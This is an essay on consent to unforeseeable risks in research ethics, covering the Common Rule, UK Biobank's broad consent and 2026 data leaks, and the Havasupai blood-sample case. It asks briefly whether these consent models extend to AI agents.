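# Consent to unforeseeable risks: what research ethics allows, and whether it extends to AI agents

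## What informed consent requires when some risks are unknown

Informed consent is the free agreement of a competent and adequately informed person to undergo a medical procedure or take part in a study. It became dominant in medicine during the twentieth century, replacing an ethos in which patients trusted the doctor to know best. Its best-known statement in research is the Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to the experiments of Nazi doctors. Under the Code, the voluntary consent of the human subject is "absolutely essential".

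Researchers struggle to inform participants fully because they run studies to learn what they don't know, and quite often that includes how the study will affect the participants. When a volunteer takes the first human dose of a drug, nobody can give a full account of its dangers. Researchers also can't fully describe the future studies that will use a donor's stored blood, because those studies haven't been designed. Regulators still allow both kinds of consent, subject to conditions.

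### What consent does and what it needs

Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, describe consent as the exercise of a right that permits someone else to do what would otherwise be impermissible. They imagine a doctor who notices an early skin cancer on a patient's neck. If she applies liquid nitrogen to it without asking, she violates his right over his body, even if the treatment is medically sound. If she explains the procedure and he agrees, the same act violates no right, because he has waived her duty not to touch him. Consent that succeeds in waiving the duty is valid consent. If a patient signs a form without giving valid consent, the procedure still violates his right.

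*Informed Consent*, Nir Eyal's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised February 2025), treats consent as one person agreeing to what another does to her, under a certain description of that act. For example, a man who agrees to an intimate examination as part of a cancer check has not agreed to the same touch for some other purpose.

Bioethicists usually list five conditions for informed consent. The person must have the capacity to decide, which someone with dementia may lack if he cannot keep the risks in mind. The choice must be voluntary, which it is not if a physician refuses to treat a patient unless he enrols in her study. The researcher must disclose the relevant information, and the person must understand it well enough and show agreement, for example by signing a form.

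Courts have judged whether disclosure is enough by what professionals in the field customarily mention, by what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or by what the particular patient would find relevant given her own values. None of these standards requires disclosing every fact.

Bromwich and Millum argue that consent can be valid even if the participant doesn't understand everything the researcher had to disclose. Researchers must disclose a lot because withholding or distorting relevant information is a kind of fraud, which gives control of the decision to the wrong person. The participant needs a fair opportunity to take the information in, so someone who skims the form for an asthma study out of laziness and signs anyway may have given valid consent. What Bromwich and Millum call the standard view requires participants to understand everything that had to be disclosed, which would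 invalidate a great deal of consent. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, note that studies over several decades have found variable and often poor understanding among participants, even of expected risks and of the fact that a treatment is experimental.

The fraud account explains a notorious case. In 1963 three researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients to find out how fast a weakened body would reject them. The physician who sought consent for most of the injections described them as a skin test for immunity and did not mention the cancer cells or the experiment. The researchers thought it did not matter that the cells were cancerous, since the body would reject any foreign cell, but they were not entitled to decide that for the patients.

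Bromwich and Millum imagine two trials of a drug that has four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first trial, the researcher knows only about A and B. She discloses both, adds that there may be unknown risks, and the participant agrees. In the second, the researcher also knows about C, but she discloses only A and B and gives the same warning about unknown risks. The consent seems valid in the first trial and invalid in the second, although both participants heard and understood the same words. The problem in the second trial is that the researcher knew about C and did not disclose it. The failure to mention D cannot explain the difference, because D was not mentioned in either trial.

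This argument has two limits. Bromwich and Millum stipulate that neither researcher is negligently ignorant, so their conclusion does not apply to a researcher who failed to run an obvious test. The example also shows only that consent can be valid despite some ignorance, and does not establish how much ignorance is compatible with it. The answer might differ between a drug whose main risks are known and one whose serious risks are nearly all unknown. Eyal writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, on the accepted view, people can give informed consent without knowing the side effects if those are unknown purely because the science is at an early stage. Some ethicists have disputed this, for instance in the debate over challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers under controlled conditions.

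### Three states of knowledge

"Unknown risk" covers several situations, and an investigator can say different things in each. Suppose a company tests a tablet that combines an old painkiller with a new compound.

- **A known harm with a known probability.** Thousands of people have taken the painkiller, and one in twenty had a headache. The investigator can give both the harm and the number.
- **A known harm with an uncertain probability.** The new compound damaged the livers of some animals at high doses. The investigator can describe liver damage, but she has no honest figure for how often it will happen in people.
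- **A harm nobody has thought of.** The combination affects some organ that no earlier test examined, in a way that no one has had reason to suspect. The investigator can only warn that such harms may exist.

A warning that some risks are unknown tells a volunteer little. It applies equally to a new vitamin pill and a drug that alters the immune system, so it gives her no reason to treat them differently. It helps her to know how limited the evidence is, including how many people have taken the drug, how long researchers followed them, and whether it works by a familiar mechanism. An investigator can explain these limits even when she cannot say what the unknown harms might be.

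Once an unforeseen reaction occurs during a study, it becomes a known harm with an uncertain probability, and participants who consented before then did so based on information that is now out of date.

### Unspecified use and unknown effect

Consent can be open about the act or about its results.

In consent to unspecified use, a person agrees before the later acts have been decided. For example, she might lend a friend her car for a month without asking where he will drive it. She knows what cars do, but she does not know what trips he will take.

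In cases of unknown effect, the act is fully described, but it has some harms that nobody knows about. For example, a person who accepts a slice of a fruit he has never eaten knows what he is about to do, but neither he nor his host can tell whether he is allergic to it.

Biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health data for later research, mainly raise the problem of unspecified use. The risks of drawing blood are well known, but nobody can list the studies that scientists will run on the sample fifteen years later. First-in-human trials, which test a new drug or procedure in people for the first time, mainly raise the problem of unknown effect. Researchers set the dose, timing and tests in advance, but they run the trial to find out how the human body reacts. AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions such as sending messages, running code or spending money, raise both problems.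 The user does not choose each action in advance, and a familiar kind of action may have consequences that neither the user nor the developer foresaw.

Unspecified uses and unknown effects call for different remedies. Someone will eventually decide on an unspecified use, and can first consult a committee, check the limits the donor set, or ask the donor again. An unknown effect involves no such decision, and investigators learn of it by looking for it or when it happens. The useful precautions are therefore slow exposure, close observation and the ability to stop.

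### What the Common Rule requires

The main US text on research consent is the Common Rule, formally the Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects, which governs research that participating federal departments conduct, support or otherwise regulate. The provisions below, which are relevant to unforeseeable risk, come from eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the continuously updated online text, as of 4 June 2026.

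| Paragraph of 45 CFR 46.116 | Content | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(2) | A description of "any reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts" | Basic element of consent |
| (b)(6) | An explanation of whether compensation and medical treatment are available after an injury | Research above minimal risk |
| (c)(1) | A statement that the treatment or procedure may involve risks that are "currently unforeseeable" | When appropriate |
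| (c)(5) | A statement that participants will receive significant new findings that may relate to their willingness to continue | When appropriate |
| (a)(6) | No wording that waives, or appears to waive, legal rights or releases anyone from liability for negligence | All consent, including broad consent |

"Reasonably foreseeable" risks include harms whether or not their probability is known, and paragraph (b)(2) does not require a numerical estimate. However, paragraph (a)(4) adopts the reasonable-person standard, which requires that participants receive the information a reasonable person would want in order to decide. It is hard to see how a form could meet that standard without disclosing that no human has ever taken the drug.

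The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) already included nearly the same warning about unforeseeable risk, in what was then paragraph (b)(1). Then as now, the warning was one of the additional elements that investigators include "when appropriate", so a study can lawfully omit it. The rule handles unspecified use separately, by allowing broad consent to later research on stored samples and data. The required elements of broad consent do not include the warning.

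Paragraph (c)(5) is also on the "when appropriate" list. Strictly, it requires the consent form to promise that participants will be told of new findings, but does not create a separate duty to tell them. Another provision requires institutions to keep records of the statements of new findings that participants received. The promise matters most for unknown effects, because it lets someone who agreed without knowing the effects reconsider once they are discovered. It differs from a summary of results provided after the study ends. Mondaq's *NIH Proposes New Requirement To Share Study Results With Research Participants* (2026) describes a draft policy on such summaries, which the National Institutes of Health proposed in August 2026. For trials, the summaries would generally be due within a year of the primary completion date or by the federal reporting deadline, whichever is later, and by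 then participants have usually lost the chance to withdraw.

Because paragraph (a)(6) bans waivers, a volunteer who accepts that the drug may hurt her in ways nobody foresaw can still sue if the investigators are negligent. But unforeseeable injuries often happen without negligence, and the ban then does little for her. Paragraph (b)(6) requires investigators to explain whether compensation is available, but does not require anyone to provide it.

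Trials of drugs and devices must usually follow a second set of regulations as well. According to the Food and Drug Administration's archived guidance, *Informed Consent Information Sheet*, a trial of a regulated product that the Department of Health and Human Services supports must follow both sets, and where they differ, the more protective regulation should apply.

The Common Rule may soon change. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article that opposes the plan, quotes an entry in the health department's regulatory agenda that describes plans for revised consent requirements and a new definition of undue influence. The department had published no proposed text by 20 September 2026, so we can only guess how the changes would affect the requirements described above.

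### Why consent is only one requirement

Under the Common Rule, a research ethics committee (called an institutional review board in the United States) must ordinarily approve a study before anyone enrols, even if volunteers are willing. According to the eCFR, the committee must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. Nobody with a conflicting interest may take part in reviewing a project. The committee can approve a study, reject it or require changes, and hospital or university officials cannot approve research that the committee has not approved.

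Informed consent is the fourth of the committee's approval criteria. The first three are that risks are minimised, that they are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits (including the value of the resulting knowledge), and that participants are selected fairly. Where appropriate, the committee must also find that the investigators have adequate plans to monitor the data for safety.

Consent removes one objection to a study, that the researcher interfered with someone's body without permission. It does not show that the design is sound, that a smaller dose would have been less informative, or that the question was worth answering. One common justification for consent is that people are the best judges of their own interests, but this justification is much weaker when nobody has thought of the harm. The volunteer knows her own values better than any doctor does, but she cannot use them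 to judge a risk that no one can describe to her. Consent still guards against deceit, and the right to leave at any time still keeps her from falling under the researchers' control, but consent offers little protection against the unforeseen harm itself.

Committees share part of that weakness, because they cannot weigh a harm that no one has imagined. The definition of "minimal risk" depends on the harm "anticipated" in the research, so a danger that nobody anticipates cannot move a study into a stricter class. Before a study begins, committees can ask whether the ignorance is excusable and whether the design exposes people to more risk than it needs to. Once the study is under way, research that needs review by the full committee generally returns to it at least once a year. Institutions must have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems involving risks "to subjects or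 others". The committee may also suspend or end a study "associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects", whether or not anyone broke a rule.

A person who uses an AI agent agrees to actions nobody has yet specified and to failures its developer cannot fully list. These may also harm people who never agreed to anything. Do the consent models that research ethics uses for research on stored samples and first doses of new drugs justify open-ended consent to such an agent? If so, which of the protections that accompany consent in research would the use of an agent also require?

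## UK Biobank: agreeing to research that has not been designed

UK Biobank is a charity that keeps samples, genetic data and health records from about 500,000 volunteers and lets scientists anywhere in the world apply to use them. The volunteers joined between 2006 and 2010, when they were aged 40 to 69. According to AP's *Health data of 500,000 members of a UK project offered for sale* (2026), more than 18,000 peer-reviewed papers have cited the data, and the research has improved the detection and treatment of dementia, cancers and Parkinson's disease.

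Nobody had planned most of this research when the volunteers signed up, so UK Biobank asked for broad consent, which is consent to a range of unspecified future research under stated limits and oversight.

### The form and the framework

UK Biobank's staff manual *Consent* (2011) describes how volunteers gave consent on a touch-screen in an assessment centre, guided by a member of staff. Two screens summarised the information leaflet, and staff invited questions. The volunteer then touched "I agree" beside each of seven statements and signed an electronic pad. Anyone who touched "I disagree" saw a message to call a member of staff, who offered further explanation. The software blocked the rest of the visit until the volunteer had signed, so in effect people had to accept all seven statements to take part.

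In one of the two most important statements, the volunteer permits access to her medical and other health-related records, and long-term storage and use of that information "for health-related research purposes", even after she dies or loses mental capacity. In the other, she permits the same for her blood and urine samples and gives up all rights to them. She also accepts that she will receive none of her results, apart from some measurements taken during the visit, and no money if the research leads to a commercial treatment.

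The form fixed the purpose of the resource as research meant to help doctors prevent, detect and treat disease, and to make society healthier. It left open who would do the research, which diseases they would study, what techniques they would use and how many years the research would continue.

A longer document, the Ethics and Governance Framework, set out the terms on which UK Biobank would run the resource. The version in UK Biobank (2007) covers consent, confidentiality and the right to withdraw, among other things. The philosopher Gulzaar Barn quotes the framework's key passages on consent in *Consent and its discontents* (2025). Because UK Biobank could not anticipate all future uses, it would seek consent for research in general that was consistent with its purpose, and further consent for anything outside the existing consent.

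UK Biobank also made four commitments to participants about access, summarised in its *Access Procedures* (2022). It would keep uses consistent with its stated aims, protect participants' anonymity and confidentiality, ensure that every project had the relevant scientific and ethics approval, and publish information about how researchers used the resource.

Under UK data protection law, UK Biobank relies mainly on "legitimate interests" and the public interest in health research to process the data, rather than on consent. The consent works as ethical permission. Barn thinks the form blurs this distinction, because a volunteer who read it could easily believe she was also giving legal permission for the use of her data.

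### What withdrawal can undo

Participants may leave at any time without giving a reason, and they can choose how far to withdraw.

| Level | Contact from UK Biobank | New information from health records | Samples and data already held |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further contact | Stops | Continues | Stay in use |
| No further access | Stops | Stops | Stay in use |
| No further use | Stops | Stops | No longer available to researchers |

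Even the third level has limits, according to the UK Biobank manual. UK Biobank destroys a participant's samples, but it may be unable to trace every remnant it has sent to laboratories. It keeps her information for audit and cannot remove her data from finished analyses. UK Biobank's current page for participants describes this level more simply, as the destruction of all information and samples.

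A participant who chooses the first level tells UK Biobank not to contact her, but her data stays in use and new records keep arriving. If the project changes in a way she would object to, UK Biobank will not tell her.

Withdrawal also requires researchers to act. In *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*, UK Biobank tells users of its online research platform to stop accessing, analysing or keeping the data of people who have withdrawn, except as its policy explicitly permits. Some participants lose the ability to withdraw. Barn points out that UK Biobank recruited people in middle and later life, many of whom will develop dementia or otherwise lose the capacity to decide, and it may keep using their data when they do.

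### One application, from registration to data

*Estimating Cancer Penetrance in Carriers of BRCA2 Pathogenic Variants*, by Xu, Shi and colleagues, used UK Biobank data (access number 50295) to study cancer risk in people who carry harmful variants of the BRCA2 gene. Under the 2022 procedures, such a project would go through these steps.

The lead researcher first registers online with a CV and a list of publications. UK Biobank's Access Team checks that she is who she claims to be, that her institution employs or engages her, and that she is a genuine researcher. It aims to finish these checks within five days. Everyone else on the project must register too.

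She then submits an application with a summary for lay readers, the names of the team members, the research question, the planned methods and the expected value for public health. The scope must be definable, and UK Biobank will reject a proposal to study "anything about everything". But it does not require a specific hypothesis, so a team may search the data for patterns that suggest one.

The Access Team checks the form, and a Scientific Team judges whether the project is health-related research in the public interest. UK Biobank sees its role as questioning the science only when a proposal looks untenable, absurd or unethical. If the Scientific Team approves a request for data, it lists the project for the Access Sub-Committee's information only. The Sub-Committee makes the decision itself when the Scientific Team recommends refusal or when a proposal raises unusual or contentious issues.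 It also considers every request for physical samples, which can run out, and every request to contact participants again.

Approval usually takes some weeks. The researcher then has 90 days to pay the fees and sign the Material Transfer Agreement, a non-negotiable contract that forbids any attempt to identify participants. UK Biobank then releases the data, either on its online platform or, for many datasets in 2022, as a download. Afterwards the researcher must submit annual reports, publish her findings and return her results so that others can use them.

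Participants have no part in any of this, although they can read a summary of the approved project on UK Biobank's website. Xu and colleagues explain that researchers who use the data need no separate ethical clearance because a regional research ethics committee has approved UK Biobank as a tissue bank. That independent committee reviewed the general arrangement, but UK Biobank's own staff and board members decide whether each use fits it. They get outside advice from a member of Ethox, a bioethics centre at Oxford, who attends the Sub-Committee's meetings.

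### Why a person might hand over the choice

Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, defend broad consent as a decision to let someone else decide. People often do this, as when a diner asks a friend to order for her, and nobody thinks the friend overrides her will by choosing the dish. People who marry also bind themselves to a future they cannot see. Sheehan and colleagues call it a fallacy to think that only specific consent, meaning consent to one described study, can be valid.

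On this view, the volunteer still needs to know how the people deciding for her will choose, what values will guide them and what they are trying to achieve. This information would be much more useful to her than a list of possible experiments. The rules on access are therefore part of the consent, and someone who gives broad consent without any idea of those rules has not really delegated anything.

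Other defenders describe broad consent as consent to a framework, made up of the biobank's aims, the core conditions for acceptable use, its governance and the way these affect participants. On this view, new studies within the framework need no new permission, but the biobank should ask participants again if the framework changes fundamentally. This test for re-consent is hard to apply, as two changes at UK Biobank show.

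Barn reports that UK Biobank can now obtain general practitioners' records directly, without approval from the practice or the participant. Participants already gave permission for access to their medical records on the consent form, and the purpose has not changed, so the framework account gives little reason to ask them again. In *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, the campaign group medConfidential makes the narrower objection that officials promised to confine certain data to research on the pandemic, then allowed UK Biobank and other approved studies to reuse them as they choose. If so, the consent form might still cover the new use, but that use would break a later, stricter promise.

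The other change was to oversight. When volunteers enrolled, the project was overseen by an Ethics and Governance Council, which UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2011) described as independent. UK Biobank has since replaced it with an Ethics Advisory Committee of its own board. If volunteers agreed to a framework, then who oversees it was surely part of what they agreed to. UK Biobank could answer that the purpose and the access test have stayed the same and that anyone may leave. The test for a "fundamental" change doesn't clearly support either side, because it doesn't say how to measure "fundamental" and is usually applied by the organisation that wants the change.

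International guidance accepts broad consent on similar grounds. The 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) allow it for stored samples if the biobank has proper governance. An ethics committee should check that each proposed study falls within what donors agreed to, and researchers need new consent if it does not. Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei, revised the same year, consent to multiple and indefinite uses is valid only if people have been informed about matters such as the biobank's purpose, risks, access rules, privacy protection and governance. The declaration also calls for an independent ethics committee to approve uses and check whether the original consent covers them. Neither text is law, but both seem to call for closer outside review of individual projects than UK Biobank's one general approval provides.

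### Objections to the delegation

Hofmann's *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?* (2009) rejects four arguments for broad consent: that the research is very beneficial, that broad consent respects autonomy, that it fits current practice, and that the risk is low. Supporters usually require the biobank to handle information safely, let people withdraw, and have an ethics board approve expanded research. Hofmann replies that such conditions either are too restrictive to allow any research or fail to address the important problems.

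Safe handling illustrates the dilemma. If it means that no data will ever escape, a biobank with thousands of users cannot promise it, but if it means only reasonable precautions, a biobank can meet the condition and still lose the data. The argument from low risk has a similar flaw. The risk of giving blood is known to be low, but nobody can say the same of all later uses without knowing what they are.

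Sheehan and colleagues have a good answer on autonomy, since a choice to delegate is still a choice. But their answer does not show that the delegate is competent or that the risk is small. Hofmann does not want to abandon biobanks and accepts that people can authorise future research on material they donate, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much the safeguards have to achieve.

Barn makes three criticisms specific to UK Biobank. First, she argues that its leaflets explained health research through examples of disease and treatment, so volunteers are unlikely to have understood the full range of lawful uses. Second, some approved users arguably fall outside the stated purpose. Insurance firms have used the data to train algorithms that predict risk, and UK Biobank has approved projects by 23andMe, which sells genetic tests to consumers. Third, some research that looked acceptable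 when it was approved was later put to an objectionable use. Scientists used the data to study the genetics of cognitive ability, and companies have since drawn on such work to offer scores that they claim predict the "intelligence" of embryos during fertility treatment.

Bromwich and Millum's imagined trials, described in the previous section, help to separate these complaints, because they show that hiding a known risk spoils consent while failing to mention a risk nobody knows does not. UK Biobank lets commercial companies apply for access on the same terms as universities. If its founders expected insurers to apply and left this out of the material, the omission resembles the hidden risk. The embryo scores are closer to the unknown risk. Barn thinks such uses arguably break the terms of consent anyway, but it seems more accurate to regard them as a failure of the later review, since nobody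 could have warned volunteers in 2006 about a product that nobody had thought of.

Some participants may find a use offensive even if it harms no one. The Havasupai, a Native American people, raised this objection to research on their blood samples. UK Biobank accepts moral limits of this kind. After The Guardian reported on a group that claimed to have its data, UK Biobank disputed the newspaper's account and said it does not allow so-called "race science". It added that participants had agreed to health research in the public interest, and that the findings should not cause harm, for example by perpetuating stereotypes. Many participants would probably welcome that reading, but it is more detailed than the seven consent statements they touched on the screen, which do not mention stereotypes or the public interest. UK Biobank was therefore interpreting the consent as well as applying it.

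The restaurant comparison has a deeper problem because the friend who orders has seen the menu. Early critics whom Barn cites, including the philosopher Heather Widdows, pointed out that UK Biobank could foresee the future research no better than the volunteers could. Experts in 2006 could not list the later uses or judge the moral significance of uses they had not imagined. For example, a study of genes and test scores looks like basic science until a clinic uses such findings to rank embryos. The volunteer's consent therefore cannot fully justify the research. By signing, she gives permission to hold and study her samples, and she keeps the right to leave. Whether a particular use is acceptable depends on its likely benefits and harms, and on whether somebody competent examines them once the use is known.

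A volunteer's signature also does not give consent for third parties, meaning people who may be harmed by an activity but were not asked to consent to it. These include the volunteer's siblings and children, and wider population groups, because genetic data reveal something about them too.

### Would it help to ask more often?

If volunteers decide too early, one remedy is to let them decide again. Dynamic consent lets participants use an online system to accept or refuse new studies, change earlier permissions, or pause their involvement. Meta consent, which the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed, lets people decide what kinds of request they want to receive and how often. Sheehan and colleagues treat meta consent as a form of dynamic consent. They prefer what they call fully articulated broad consent, which openly gives researchers and the governance process authority over later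 choices.

| Model | What the participant decides | What it costs the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic consent | Which studies or types of study to join, as they arise | Repeated reading and choosing; reliable access to a computer |
| Meta consent | Which kinds of request to receive, and how often | A detailed choice on reaching adulthood, with reminders to review it every few years |
| Fully articulated broad consent | Whether to hand later choices to a described process | Control over individual studies; effort to understand how the process decides |

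The main worry about dynamic consent is fatigue. If the system sends every new project to every participant, people may start to accept without reading, refuse everything or stop answering. Sheehan and colleagues note that this could produce broad or even blanket consent by default, which the system was meant to prevent. Blanket consent covers any future use, with no limits and no continuing oversight. If participants have to look for new projects themselves, they need enough time to respond before the work begins. People without computers may drop out, which would exclude them and bias the research.

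Defenders of dynamic consent can answer part of this, as Sheehan and colleagues admit. A participant who dislikes frequent questions can switch them off. But under every model, researchers still have to decide which new projects need a new request for consent. Asking more often also doesn't help participants foresee a use that nobody has proposed yet. Participants asked about a study of cognition might have approved it without guessing that it would lead to the embryo scores.

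UK Biobank had reason to choose the broad model, since asking half a million people about each project would have been very expensive. But Barn notes that some members of the public and other stakeholders in the original consultations wanted individuals to be able to opt out of studies that conflicted with their values. UK Biobank doesn't offer that option, so a participant who supports cancer research but objects to insurers using the data has to accept both uses or withdraw entirely.

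The question came up again when UK Biobank proposed to obtain tissue that hospitals had stored during participants' medical care. The 2006 consent form mentions medical records, blood and urine, but whether it also covers tumour tissue in a hospital archive is open to interpretation. Researchers working for the charity's Ethics Advisory Committee argued that finding out how participants understand consent matters more than devising another type of it. UK Biobank would have to ask participants, because the form's wording cannot show how they understand consent.

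### What happened when the data got out

In March 2026 journalists found that UK Biobank data had appeared online dozens of times. Approved researchers had accidentally posted files while sharing code on GitHub, a website for programmers. According to Arab48's report on the leaked volunteer data (2026), one dataset held millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants. The files did not include names, but the journalists found one volunteer's diagnoses using the person's month and year of birth and details of an operation. UK Biobank had sent GitHub about 80 legal notices in the second half of 2025 to have files removed. It rejected the privacy concerns, and its chief executive, Rory Collins, said it knew of no participant who had been identified through its data.

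A more serious breach followed in April, when sellers advertised UK Biobank data on a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. In *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, Murray (2026) reported three listings, at least one of which appeared to contain data from all 500,000 volunteers. Alibaba removed them, and the government believed that nobody had bought the data. The listings included no names, addresses or telephone numbers. But AP reported that the data could include sex, age, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status and lifestyle habits, and the minister could not completely guarantee that nobody could be identified.

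The charity's Oversight Committee traced the listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals (UK Biobank, 2026). In one case, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's login to export the data. In another, a temporary employee used a registered researcher's account. The access process had checked the institutions, the lead researchers and the purpose of the work, and the contract forbade what these people did, but no system checked what users exported from the platform.

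UK Biobank allowed approved researchers to download most data until mid-2024, when it moved nearly all access to the online platform. It restricted downloads of participants' data there, but researchers could still export their results, and nobody screened the exported files for individual records. In 2025 UK Biobank, the National Health Service in England and the government agreed to keep general practitioners' records off the platform until such screening existed, but researchers continued to use other kinds of sensitive data without it. The committee apologised that UK Biobank "had not moved quickly enough" in policing how researchers used the data.

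Murray told Parliament that the data came only from people who had given explicit consent, knowing that UK Biobank would share it with researchers globally. This is true, but people consent to an act as it is described to them, and these volunteers had agreed to health research by approved scientists. Their agreement did not permit a sale on a shopping site, so it has no bearing on the breach.

The breach also weakens the claim that the risk to participants is low. Re-identification is a known harm with an uncertain probability, and someone who joined in 2006 accepted a risk that depends partly on technology invented since. The committee found a "lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" on the subject and recommended new research that takes account of future AI models. The same report assures participants that researchers receive no information that could identify participants even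 indirectly, which is difficult to reconcile with what the journalists did in March.

UK Biobank closed the platform, banned those responsible and promised to carry out all nine of the committee's recommendations. In *A message to our participants*, Collins had at first described a strict limit on the size of exported files and daily monitoring. The June report set a stricter condition, keeping the platform shut until UK Biobank could check outputs, by hand to begin with. It was still closed when UK Biobank announced the findings in *A message for researchers*. The charity also plans to make researchers confirm that they have deleted old downloads, and to audit some of them. A participant who withdraws by choosing "no further use" depends on those researchers to delete their copies of her data.

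medConfidential called the review neither comprehensive nor forensic. One reason for caution is visible in the membership. The committee included two outside experts from the charity's information governance committee, and an independent risk adviser assisted it, but the chair of the Access Committee was also a member. He was helping to review a system that his own committee oversaw. Barn had drawn attention to a similar weakness before the breach, when she described how an in-house committee took over from the independent council. Widdows had warned still earlier that broad consent depends on safeguards that work, because participants are trusting UK Biobank not to misuse what they gave.

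The committee reported that few participants had asked to withdraw. The participants who advised UK Biobank after the breach evidently wanted to help repair the damage. The low number of withdrawals may also reflect continued support for the research, but it is weak evidence of that because many participants heard about the breach late. The committee concluded that UK Biobank had "taken too long to contact the participants", and UK Biobank is now trying to get contact details for all of them so it can write to everyone on the same day.

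## The Havasupai samples: when later research goes beyond what donors accepted

UK Biobank participants knew they were giving samples to health research in general, but members of the Havasupai Tribe who gave blood to Arizona State University researchers in the early 1990s believed it was for a study of diabetes. Researchers there and elsewhere also used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The research caused no physical injury, but many donors objected strongly when they found out.

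### From the blood draws to the settlement

The fullest public account is in the Arizona Court of Appeals' 2008 decision in *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents*. The judges took most of their facts from an investigation by Stephen Hart, a Phoenix lawyer. Because of the stage the case had reached, they had to read those facts in the plaintiffs' favour.

The Havasupai live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at the university who had worked with them since 1963, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin recruited Therese Markow, a geneticist, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested, but he didn't rule it out. According to the court, she applied almost immediately for a grant to study schizophrenia in the tribe and received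 it.

In May 1990 the tribal council authorised research into a genetic link with diabetes, according to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*. But the consent forms gave a wider purpose, to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". The same article claims that nobody sought written consent, which seems inconsistent with its own description of the forms. *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* reports that the university's review board had approved studies of both diabetes and schizophrenia.

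Between 1990 and 1992 the researchers took blood from more than 200 people. Some later articles put the number of donors at about 400, but that may be the number of samples. *Informed consent process at center of another suit* reports the tribe's claim that researchers took nearly 400 samples from more than 180 donors. In return for the tribe's help, the university let 15 members attend some summer courses free.

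The diabetes work ended quickly. In November 1991, Markow reported that the donors' genes varied too little to support a genetic explanation. Martin thought the project was over, but researchers kept using the samples for at least four doctoral dissertations and various papers.

Martin learned of this in 2002. In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a student's dissertation defence and asked him how he had obtained the donors' permission. The court described his answer as equivocal at best, while the plaintiffs' *Tilousi Opening Brief* (2008) claims he readily admitted that he had not obtained consent. Two months later the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from the reservation.

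The tribe sued in early 2004, as did Tilousi and 51 other members. The tribe had offered to settle for $50 million, and the individuals for $10 million in total. A federal judge dismissed several claims, including the individuals' claim for lack of informed consent, as Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (2009) reports. The remaining claims went back to a state court, which dismissed them because the plaintiffs' letters of claim lacked facts to support the sums demanded. An appeals court reversed that decision in November 2008.

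In April 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe and return the blood samples, according to Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*. The university also agreed to help build a clinic and a high school on the reservation.

### What the case left undecided

No court ruled on whether the donors' consent was valid. The appeal concerned only the letters of claim, and the case then settled without a finding of liability.

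| Question | Well supported | Disputed or never decided |
|---|---|---|
| What did donors hear? | The tribe had asked for help with diabetes, and Martin described the project as centred on it | Whether anyone mentioned schizophrenia when taking blood |
| What did the form cover? | The causes of "behavioral/medical disorders" | Whether someone who had heard only about diabetes had validly agreed to more |
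| What did researchers do? | They published work on schizophrenia, inbreeding and migration | Whether they also lost or destroyed samples, as the plaintiffs alleged |
| What harm followed? | The tribe objected publicly and banished the university | How much distress each donor suffered, and whether the university was liable for it |

The form's wording affects each study differently. Schizophrenia is plainly a behavioural or medical disorder, so the form covered research on it. The complaint about that study therefore depends on what the researchers told donors. If donors heard only about diabetes while Markow was already seeking money to study schizophrenia, the case resembles Bromwich and Millum's second imagined trial, in which the researcher withholds something she knows, and the form's vague wording would not make the consent valid.

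Research on ancient migration from Asia is not about a disorder, so it seems to fall outside even the written consent form, regardless of what anyone said aloud. Inbreeding is a harder case because it can affect health, so whether the form covers it depends on each paper's research question.

The Havasupai case is therefore only partly an example of unspecified use. The researchers may well not have foreseen the migration studies in 1990, but according to the court, at least one of them intended to study schizophrenia from the start. Better disclosure could have dealt with the schizophrenia study. For unplanned uses, the donors needed someone to check new projects against the original agreement or to come back and ask them. They found out about the migration research only because a member of the tribe happened to attend a student's presentation of it.

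### Harm without injury

According to Chicago-Kent College of Law, the Havasupai regarded the schizophrenia and inbreeding research as stigmatising. They said they would have refused the migration research because it conflicts with their religious belief that they began as a people in the Grand Canyon. One member complained that the researchers had challenged "our identity and our origins with our own blood".

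De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016), in *The moral concerns of biobank donors*, call such concerns "non-welfare interests". Besides her welfare interest in keeping her health and privacy, a donor has a non-welfare interest in not contributing to research that conflicts with her moral, religious or cultural beliefs, even if the research never otherwise affects her life.

De Vries and colleagues concede that the schizophrenia research would arguably have done the Havasupai no harm if they had never learned of it. That is right if harm means distress, but the researchers are better described as having wronged the donors by using their blood for something they had not agreed to, with the distress coming later. If distress were the whole problem, the researchers could have avoided it by keeping the work secret, and secrecy would surely have made their conduct worse. Suppose a woman gives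 money to a charity to buy schoolbooks, and the charity spends it on a political campaign she opposes. She has a serious complaint even before she finds out, though she is no poorer than she expected to be.

The discovery may also have affected people's health. In an August 2003 letter, lawyers for 29 members wrote that many of their clients now feared going to the clinic or giving blood for a diagnosis. If so, research that began as an attempt to help with diabetes made some people less willing to have it treated. The state judge who dismissed the cases objected that the lawyers hadn't identified which clients were afraid, or of what.

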